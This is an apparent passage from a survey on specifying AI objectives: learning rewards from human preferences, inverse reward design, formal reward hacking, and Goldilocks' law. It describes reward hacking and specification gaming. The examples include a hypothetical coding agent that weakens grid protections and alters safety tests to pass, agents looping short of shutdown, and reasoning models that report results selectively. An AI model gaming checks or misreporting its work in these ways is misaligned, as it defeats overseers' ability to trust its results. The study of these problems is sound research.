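The designers might add a second constraint requiring the robot to clean at least five rooms per shift on average. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The robot now collects the most reward by running Careful on 44% of shifts, Fast on 20% and Sham on 36%. It averages exactly 0.1 broken vases and five cleaned rooms per shift, but it spends more than a third of its shifts dumping dirt and picking it up again. A minimum of 6.8 rooms would rule out Sham completely, but the designers would need to know the best the robot could do before they could choose that number.

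## The view that objectives should be learned from human preferences

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. The cleaning robot's designers might never think to forbid dumping dirt and picking it up again, but if they watched recordings of Sham and Careful side by side, they would see at once which was better. Some researchers therefore propose collecting many such judgements and using a program to find a reward that fits them.

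Learning objectives from human preferences is attractive partly for practical reasons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a reward as trial and error, in which an engineer picks numbers, sees what the agent does and adjusts them. People who compare recordings of the agent only have to judge its behaviour. Learning from such comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

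### From choices to a reward

A typical project goes through four steps:

1. The agent acts, and a program records short clips of its behaviour.
2. People watch the clips in pairs and choose the better one.
3. A program fits a reward function, called a reward model, to their choices.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the rewards.

The third step needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. Most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards in clips A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

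P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%.

Suppose people choose Careful over Fast three times in four, and Careful over Sham nine times in ten. These odds, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, correspond to reward gaps of ln 3 (about 1.10) and ln 9 (about 2.20). If we set Careful's reward at 0, Fast gets −1.10 and Sham gets −2.20. The gap between Fast and Sham is then 1.10, so the formula predicts that people would choose Fast over Sham three times in four, even if nobody has compared them. A limited number of choices can therefore rank many behaviours.

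In practice the reward model is a neural network that gives a reward to every step of a clip. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss, which for each choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.11 when P is 90%, 0.69 when P is 50% and 2.30 when P is 10%. People judge whole clips, so the network has to learn which steps to credit without labels for individual steps.

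People's choices between clips don't fully determine the reward function. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that adding the same number to every step's reward can change the best policy, even though it leaves the predicted choices unchanged when the clips are equally long. An agent that loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal does best by getting there quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, it gains 1 on every step and does best by never getting there. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why developers often make every episode the same length.

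For language models, the fourth step usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the objective as

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. In the solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With β = 0.1, it makes the answer about 22,000 times as likely, so the reward model's errors matter much more.

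### From backflips to rubrics

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method widely known in 2017 with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. In their best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but awkward to define in a reward function. It learned from about 900 comparisons between video clips, which a person made in less than an hour. By 2022, developers were using the same approach to train language models, with people comparing answers instead of clips.

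Language-model developers now draw on several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, they can often check the answer or run tests. For other tasks, they can write principles and have a model apply them. An early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as a method in which the model evaluates and revises its own outputs against a written constitution, which replaces much of the human labelling.

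A constitution applies to every request, while a rubric usually lists criteria for one request or one kind of task. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on. A grader, often another language model, supplies the scores.

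A rubric for the cleaning robot might give 3 points for cleaning at least five rooms, 2 for leaving every vase intact and 1 for keeping collected dirt off the floor. Careful gets 6 and Sham gets 2. If Fast breaks one vase on half its shifts and none on the others, it averages 5. The ranking is right, but someone still had to choose the weights. If leaving every vase intact earned 0 points instead of 2, Fast would tie with Careful.

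Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that they help even where a program can check it, because a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right result. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run with 402 prompts, a fifth of them held back for validation. Experts had written an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and a Gemini model graded the responses. On a separate test of instruction-following, the model did at least as well after training as before on eight of nine types of instruction, though the largest gain was only 4.5 percentage points.

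Some methods that use written criteria still depend on preference data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge answers with it. Both models receive a reward when the judge's verdict matches the choice recorded in a preference dataset, so the quality of those choices limits the quality of the rubrics.

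All these methods produce a reward, so the view that objectives should be learned concerns where the specification comes from and doesn't settle the earlier disputes. A learned reward that depends only on the latest step still can't specify that a robot should mop exactly one of two halls. And an agent trained on people's choices won't necessarily adopt what people want as its goal.

### Treating the reward as evidence

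An agent normally maximises a reward fitted to human preferences as though that reward were certainly correct. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that these preferences date from when the data was collected, while users and the world keep changing. In a stronger version of the view, the agent remains uncertain about the goal and treats whatever people write, choose or do as evidence about it.

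Inverse reward design, the 2017 proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, does this for rewards that people write by hand. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. In its simplest form, the assumption is

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ e^(V)

where V is the value, by the true goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the written reward to the goal.

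Suppose the cleaning robot thinks its designers might want either clean rooms or pick-ups for their own sake. The designers chose between the rewards "1 per pick-up" and "1 per clean room" while picturing a robot with a sealed container in a building without vases. In that building both rewards lead to Fast, which scores 10 by either goal. The designers could therefore have written either reward whichever goal they had, so the robot can't infer their goal from their choice of "1 per pick-up". It has to rely on its prior beliefs, say a 20% chance that they want pick-ups and an 80% chance that they want clean rooms.

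Now the robot starts work with a container that opens. Sham is worth 12 if the designers want pick-ups and 1 if they want clean rooms, so its expected value is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. Fast is worth 10 either way. The robot avoids Sham, although Sham earns the most under the reward as written. It would prefer Sham to Fast only if it believed the designers wanted pick-ups with probability above 9/11, or about 82%.

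The same reasoning can protect the vases. The designers pictured a building without any, so their silence isn't evidence that vases are worthless. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a broken vase matters as much as 20 clean rooms and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all, the expected loss is 10 per broken vase. Fast is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot chooses Careful, which is worth 6.

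This result depends on the robot's initial beliefs. If it had started with a 50% chance that the designers want pick-ups, Sham would be worth 6.5 and would beat Careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their agent more cautious by having it plan for the worst of the goals it finds plausible. The worst case is 1 for Sham, 0 for Fast and 6 for Careful, so a cautious robot picks Careful with either initial belief. In a test on a grid where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward, their agent mostly avoided the lava. But if an agent treats enough goals as plausible, every plan may score badly under at least one of them, and the agent may do nothing.

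The robot also has to know which building its designers had in mind. Suppose it believes they tested their reward in one where it could dump dirt. There, "1 per pick-up" leads to Sham. By the formula, designers who want clean rooms would write that reward instead of "1 per clean room" about 0.01% of the time, compared with 88% for designers who want pick-ups. The robot would become more than 99.9% sure that its designers want pick-ups, and it would confidently run Sham even if they had just been careless.

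Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed in 2016, extends the idea from a written reward to a continuing interaction between a person and a robot. The two play a game in which they share a reward that only the person knows. The robot can learn by watching and asking, and the person has a reason to teach. For instance, the person might deliberately walk around a vase to teach the robot to avoid it, even though that isn't the quickest way across the room.

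In the example above, a robot that can't ask about the vases runs Careful and gets 6. A robot that can ask learns half the time that the vases don't matter and runs Fast for 10, and half the time that they do and runs Careful for 6. The average is 8, so asking is worth two clean rooms. A robot already certain of its reward would gain nothing by asking.

Learning from people in this way requires a theory of how their behaviour relates to their goals. If someone knocks over a vase, for example, the robot must decide whether it was an accident. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour is consistent with people pursuing their preferences and with people systematically doing the opposite. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second, so any method that learns from choices must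 start with assumptions about how people choose.

### Judging decisions or outcomes

Researchers usually assume that people compare clips by their partial return, which is the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits the wall. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scraped car has lost reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

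They propose a model based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If chance plays no part in the environment,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given state. The model then uses the Bradley–Terry formula with regret in place of reward, and the clip with less regret is the likelier choice.

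Suppose a delivery van loses 1 for each move, earns 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and starts five moves away. In clip A it drives three moves towards the destination. In clip B it drives three moves away and picks up a coin. The partial returns are −3 and −2, so the standard model predicts that 73% of people will choose B. If there are no other coins on the way, the best possible return from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. Clip A ends two moves from the destination, and the best possible return from there is 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. Clip B ends eight moves from the destination, and the best possible return from there is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5. The regret model therefore predicts that over 99% will choose A.

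To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a similar delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model fit these choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, and the partial return model about 54%.

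The researchers then fitted rewards to the choices and tested the resulting policies. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the clip pairs specifically to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than random driving.

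A wrong model of how people choose can also distort what the learned reward means. People will probably prefer a clip in which the cleaning robot drives towards a dirty room to one in which it drives in circles, although it cleans nothing in either. A developer who assumes people choose by partial return will conclude that driving towards a dirty room is itself rewarding, when it is only a means to cleaning. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error, in which a measure of how good each decision was is used as the reward.

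The dispute matters less for single answers from a chatbot. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that the difference between the models largely disappears when each clip contains only one step. The dispute should matter more for agents that work through long tasks.

Researchers also tried changing people's choices to fit the preference model. When the screen displayed each clip's regret or partial return, people's choices moved towards whichever figure they saw. Teaching people to calculate one of the figures also worked, with ten people in each group. But the regret training had no detectable effect when people moved to a new game, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question helped in some cases. These methods can make preference data more useful, but they also show that a recorded choice depends partly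 on how it was obtained.

### What judges miss and where they disagree

A person can only judge what a clip shows. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object had learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Suppose half the clips of Sham leave out the dumping. If viewers of those clips prefer Sham to Careful nine times in ten, and viewers of the other half prefer Careful nine times in ten, the two policies tie overall and the reward model gives them equal reward. Hiring more viewers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

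Disagreement between people causes a different problem. Developers usually pool many people's choices and fit one reward to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how many others it ranks above on each person's list.

Suppose 60% of a building's tenants rank three policies, from best to worst, as Fast, Careful, Sham. The other 40%, who own the vases, rank them Careful, Sham, Fast. If developers show tenants only Fast and Careful, Fast wins by 60% to 40%. If they show all three pairs equally often, Fast wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other policies, for a score of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Careful wins 40% of its comparisons with Fast and all of its comparisons with Sham, for a score of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The fitted reward then ranks Careful above Fast. The ranking changes only because the developers included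 Sham, which every tenant considers worse than Careful.

Some people may also decline to choose. Drago and colleagues give the example of an expert who compares a faster car with a safer one and finds neither better overall. Developers commonly discard such answers, even though they show where two objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues would record "incomparable" as a separate answer and fit a reward with several dimensions. Fitting becomes harder because any model with certain basic properties has a non-convex loss, as they prove, so the usual search may settle on a poor fit. Designers would still have to decide how much safety to give up for speed.

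Even a clear choice doesn't reveal why someone made it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. For example, it gives the same weight to a choice made by a tenant who can't stand a robot's noise as to one made by a tenant who thinks it is wrong to break other people's property.

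### A reward model that is nearly right

Gans shows that training on a reward model can make a language model's answers worse, even if the judges see everything and agree, and the reward model predicts their choices well.

In his invented example, a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true chance of being acceptable. The reward model's score is a weighted sum, with 60% of the weight on that chance and 40% on an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to favour.

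| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks good on the original model's answers. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with true acceptability, and 92% of the time it correctly ranks two different answers drawn at random. It is seriously wrong only about the third answer, which the original model hardly ever gives.

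Before training, the average acceptability is 0.743. Under the formula for the new probabilities, moderate training with β = 0.04 raises the average to 0.86, mainly because the first answer replaces the second. Stronger training favours the third answer, which lowers the average to 0.55 at β = 0.005 and towards 0.4 as β goes to 0. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss this decline.

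The example shows that this can happen, but Gans doesn't estimate how often it does. He also proves that this kind of training never lowers the average if the reward equals true acceptability. For an imperfect reward, he recommends a larger β.

He also suggests leaving the original model unchanged and selecting among its answers afterwards, especially when users want different things. This keeps more options available, but it doesn't correct a bad reward model. If the original model writes 100 answers to this prompt, there is an 87% chance that the third answer is among them. When it is, the same reward model will pick it.

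### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the target of training, however accurately developers measure them. Preferences change as people learn and reflect, and they can adapt to bad circumstances. People also construct them from values and reasons that a ranking doesn't record. If an assistant serves someone for years, it's unclear whether it should satisfy the preferences they have now, those they will have later, or those the assistant has encouraged.

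They propose that an AI system should instead follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would help someone think through a hard choice without claiming to know which option is best, and might refuse to help them hurt someone else. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up those preferences favours such a model, but a fair standard might give the copyright holders a veto.

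On this account, developers have misdescribed what they already do. When raters decide which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, they are usually judging how well each answer meets a standard, so their choices are evidence about that standard and may not show what they would want as users.

That observation also supports the best reply, that the proposal changes little about the method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade one value against another. For general assistants, they suggest training on human judgements of how an ideal assistant would behave. Developers would still collect judgements and train on them, so they would still face partial views, disagreement and over-trained reward models. Negotiation doesn't avoid the difficulty of combining opinions either. *Positive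 Alignment* describes a version of Constitutional AI that takes its principles from public deliberation, but when the public disagrees, someone has to decide which principles to adopt.

Norms also conflict. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that people can manipulate language models by exploiting conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It attributes this vulnerability to training that reinforces particular responses to particular prompts without teaching models to reason about which norm should prevail. Calling the target "norms" instead of "preferences" wouldn't fix that if the training stayed the same.

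The reply is convincing about method, but the choice of target still matters. If the developers ask only the 60% of tenants who like Fast, a perfectly fitted reward will send the robot past the other tenants' vases at full speed. A standard for cleaners could forbid breaking other people's property, no matter how many tenants would accept the breakage in return for cleaner rooms.

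## How much harm a slightly wrong objective does

Researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong reward, constraint or model of people's preferences can do. If small errors do little harm, designers can keep correcting the specification until the remaining errors are tolerable. If a small error can ruin the result, it may be safer to limit how hard the agent optimises.

### When a higher score means a worse result

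Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy with the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the score and makes the result worse.

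Suppose the cleaning robot's designers value a clean room at 1 and a broken vase at −10. The true returns are then 6 for Careful, 5 for Fast and 1 for Sham. The original proxy, which counts pick-ups, gives 6, 10 and 12. A robot that moves from Careful to Sham doubles its proxy score while its true return falls from 6 to 1.

Some inaccurate proxies are harmless. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the score makes the owner worse off. If it rewards only the attic, the robot can raise its score by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which leaves the owner with one clean room rather than two.

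Rounding the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are together worth 2.5, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Roughly, designers can leave out details if all the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail they keep.

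These examples involve a finite number of policies. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks some policies above others but doesn't rank them all exactly as the true reward does. But if the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning it can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

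For example, suppose the cleaning robot's designers replace the pick-up count with a bonus of 1 for each shift in which it cleans at least five rooms. Careful and Fast get 1 and Sham gets 0. The bonus gives Careful and Fast the same score, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two policies, so it is unhackable as long as the robot must choose one of the three.

The robot could also choose at random at the start of each shift. If it runs Careful on 90% of shifts and Sham on 10%, its average bonus is 0.9 and its true return is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Switching to Fast raises the bonus to 1 and lowers the true return to 5.

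The 90% figure comes from a general argument. By the true reward, Fast is as good as a mixture of 80% Careful and 20% Sham. By the bonus, it is as good as 100% Careful. Any mixture between these two, such as 90% Careful and 10% Sham, is better than Fast by the true reward but worse by the bonus. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if every policy matches the same mixture by both measures, in which case they rank all policies in the same order. The proof is harder for policies that choose at random at every step, but Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem.

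The result sounds worse than it is, because the definition counts even tiny reversals and reversals that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so a dishwashing reward that ranks solving climate change too low does little harm. They suggest that future definitions ignore small reversals or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it. They also cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which agents hacked faulty proxies in five of nine settings.

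A guarantee for fewer policies may be enough in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves such a guarantee for just two, a reference policy and the policy that maximises the proxy. If training moves an agent from the first to the second and its proxy score rises, the true return can't have fallen. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies in between, which matters if developers stop training early.

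Skalse and colleagues lean towards limiting optimisation. A reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, is a proxy for everything else people care about, so it is almost certainly hackable. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

### A three-state example of severe harm

Hackability indicates whether a proxy can mislead an agent, but not how badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment in which a small error, giving some reward for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself, leads to the worst possible behaviour.

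The environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state.

We can picture the cleaning robot waiting in a corridor for a room to become free, then standing in the doorway, where it is in people's way, and then cleaning the room. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. If the robot always moves on when it can, it averages

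0.01 × (100 − 1) / (1 + 2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

per step. The worst it can do is to stop in the doorway forever, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the designers reward standing in the doorway with 5 instead of −1, because it usually means that a room is about to be cleaned. Under this proxy reward, a robot that stays in the doorway gets 5 on every step. One that keeps cleaning rooms gets about 1.03 per step, since it spends nearly all its time in the corridor. The robot therefore stays in the doorway, even though the proxy gives 20 times as much for cleaning a room as for a step in the doorway. Any doorway reward above about 0.99 would have the same effect.

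The environment is this sensitive because the agent can't often visit the state with the high reward, and it can often visit another state that leads to high reward but is itself much worse than average. If a room were always free, the robot could visit the high-reward state often. It would then average 35 per step by cleaning rooms, even under the same faulty proxy, and the error would do no harm.

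Marklund and colleagues define the error precisely as confusing a state's reward with its value, which includes the rewards it is expected to lead to. The proxy is a blend of the two,

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

up to a change of scale or the addition of a constant. In the robot's case, the doorway is worth about 97 more than the corridor, and the clean room about 99 more, so by value alone the doorway is nearly as good as the clean room. A blend with only 3% value is enough to keep the robot in the doorway. The theorem says that for any fixed share of value, however small, the best policy under the proxy gets the worst possible true return once M is large enough and ε small enough.

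Learning a reward from people's choices can accidentally produce this error if people look ahead when they compare moves but the reward is fitted as if they don't. With unlimited data, and under certain conditions on which moves people compare, the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant, so the blend is 100% value. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, the resulting policy is the worst possible for any M above about 1.01. More data doesn't help, because the error comes from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

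A designer who recognises the problem can avoid it by rewarding only the change in value, as potential-based shaping does. The robot then gains nothing by staying in the doorway, because the value of its position isn't changing. So this example supports refining the specification as well as limiting optimisation, provided designers know which kind of error they have made.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues consider their exact definition of the error too strict for most real cases. But they find similar behaviour in a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Fetching the key would have ended its supply of reward.

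They also describe how the error could affect shutdown. Suppose the designers want an agent to shut itself down, and their reward gives it some credit for steps toward shutdown. The agent may keep taking such steps without finishing, because shutting down would end the reward. This differs from the usual worry that an agent will avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other aim.

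### Judging outcomes or judging actions

Most known examples of reward hacking are fairly harmless, like the agent on the ladder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when reward hacking would be catastrophic. It focuses on consequentialist objectives, which score an agent only by the outcomes it produces. Deontological objectives score the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do.

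A consequentialist objective for the cleaning robot would count the clean rooms at the end of a shift. A deontological one might score each movement by how closely it matched a human cleaner's. The imitating robot would be unlikely to dump dirt and pick it up again, because cleaners don't do that, but it would also be unlikely to discover a better way to clean than any person knows. Judging outcomes is attractive because people could, for example, reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves.

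The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome can be as detailed as a record of everything the agent will observe. The agent receives a proxy reward, learns how the environment works, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

To say what counts as a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two baselines, each of which involves a different kind of ignorance.

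The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but leaves the world more or less as it was.

The "primordial value" is the best expected result when the agent knows the environment perfectly and maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Suppose the reward is an untrained network that scores camera images. A superintelligent robot would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

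In the cases of concern, the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is much higher. A catastrophe is any result below a chosen safety threshold between the two. By this definition, only a highly capable agent is likely to cause a catastrophe. An agent could do even worse than the primordial value by deliberately pursuing the opposite of what the designer wanted, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

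Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. The agent might reduce the number of power cuts by weakening the protections that cause most of them, and then alter the tests so that the software still passes. Both scores would improve while the risk of a huge blackout rose. The designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

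### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the designer's wishes that a safe proxy must contain:

bits of information ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The largest of these averages is a. The other factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

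D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

where v is the safety threshold and u is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D grows as u approaches 0, which means that it grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those an arbitrary goal would lead to.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent will be able to reach one outcome in 1,000, but the designers don't know which outcomes will be reachable. If they knew, they could name one safe, reachable outcome, which would take about 10 bits. Since they don't, they need a proxy that picks out a safe outcome from each of 1,000 possible sets of reachable ones. For the result to be safe nine times in ten, D is about 8.5 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 1,000 × 8.5 = 8,500 bits about what the designers want.

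Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This would total millions or billions of terabytes, far more than any designer could provide.

These figures are illustrations, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the threshold is 0.5, u is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to collect through comparisons, because a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, and OpenAI's backflipping robot learned from only about 900 choices. But the text that language models learn from also contains information about what people want, so 4 billion bits may be obtainable.

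### Which assumptions do the work

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other, even if the two are almost identical. People don't value outcomes this way. A world with one more broken vase is about as good as one where the vase is intact, and a rule such as "nobody gets hurt" covers countless outcomes.

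Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups that each share a single reward. Different groups are still independent. The minimum has the same form, except that *a* now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. Grouping would help if it made *a* much larger. They argue that it might not, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments, so an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group probably can't reach the others.

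This answer is partial because it covers generalisation within a group but not from one group to another, which is how a rule about injuries generalises. The argument seems to depend mainly on how far a learned reward can do the same. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work.

The theorem also assumes that how good an outcome is has no connection with whether it is reachable, and that the agent finds the exact policy that maximises the proxy. Real training rarely finds that policy. For example, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that stops at Fast because it has never tried Sham.

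The theorem also depends on the designer fixing the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who could wait would need to specify only which of the outcomes the agent could reach were good. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that keeps asking people what they want, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues consider this kind of continual learning a promising remedy, but they haven't proved that it prevents catastrophe.

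Under these assumptions, the result applies equally to learned and handwritten rewards, because the minimum depends on how much information the proxy contains, not on whether that information came from code, people's choices or a written constitution. Collecting more preferences helps only if they add enough information.

Constraints are a less clear case. If designers turn a limit into a fixed penalty, the agent maximises an ordinary reward and the theorem applies. The theorem doesn't directly cover a separate limit on average cost, though a limit on measured outcomes also needs information about the designers' wishes. A rule about actions, such as never opening the dirt container, is deontological, and the theorem doesn't cover it at all. Skalse and colleagues list constraints among the alternatives to plain reward maximisation that may be more promising, but don't prove them safe.

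Today's AI systems also differ from those the theorem describes. Developers usually train a language model for a limited time and then freeze its weights, so the deployed model isn't explicitly maximising anything, though it might still behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues say future work should establish when frozen systems are safe.

### Limiting capability by the right amount

If the designers can't supply enough information, they can make the agent less capable. The second main result of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is that an imperfect proxy can then be useful. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and chooses a new mixture of policies that maximises

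λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(new mixture ‖ starting mixture)

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is 0, the agent keeps its initial policy, and as λ grows, its policy approaches the one that maximises the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still, for some λ, give an expected result better than the contemporary value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, requires only that some starting policies might turn out better than others.

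Developers use this formula, with λ equal to 1/β, to keep a language model close to its original version. In Gans's invented example, too, moderate pressure improved the model's answers and strong pressure made them worse.

Despite its name, the law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designers' proxy is suitable. Suppose the cleaning robot starts by choosing among its three policies with equal probability, for an average true return of 4. If its proxy is the number of pick-ups, every positive λ lowers the true return, because the proxy ranks the policies in exactly the wrong order. The law also doesn't specify how large the improvement will be or how to find the right λ.

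### Exploits by reasoning models

These theorems concern what could happen to agents that optimise well. Experiments on language models measure how often the models exploit a faulty specification, not how much harm they do.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested models in eight settings, five of which didn't involve programming. In each one, a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. Some tasks had no honest solution that would get full marks. In others, the model could make its results look better by being selective about what it reported or whom it asked for feedback.

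Every frontier model in the study exploited the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is of little use for judging the models people use now. The comparison of models before and after training is more useful.

The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had used reinforcement learning to train the first model to reason, which produced the second. The second model's exploit rate was between 32% and 170% higher than the first's in all four pairs. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% would turn a rate of 10% into 27%.

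The OLMo models had the smallest increase, but the first of that pair had already learned from reasoning written by other reasoning models. Among the other pairs, the smallest increase was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to R1. On average, rates rose by 301% in the programming settings and by 43% in the rest. Much of the training used programming tasks, so the models may have learned to exploit similar tasks then.

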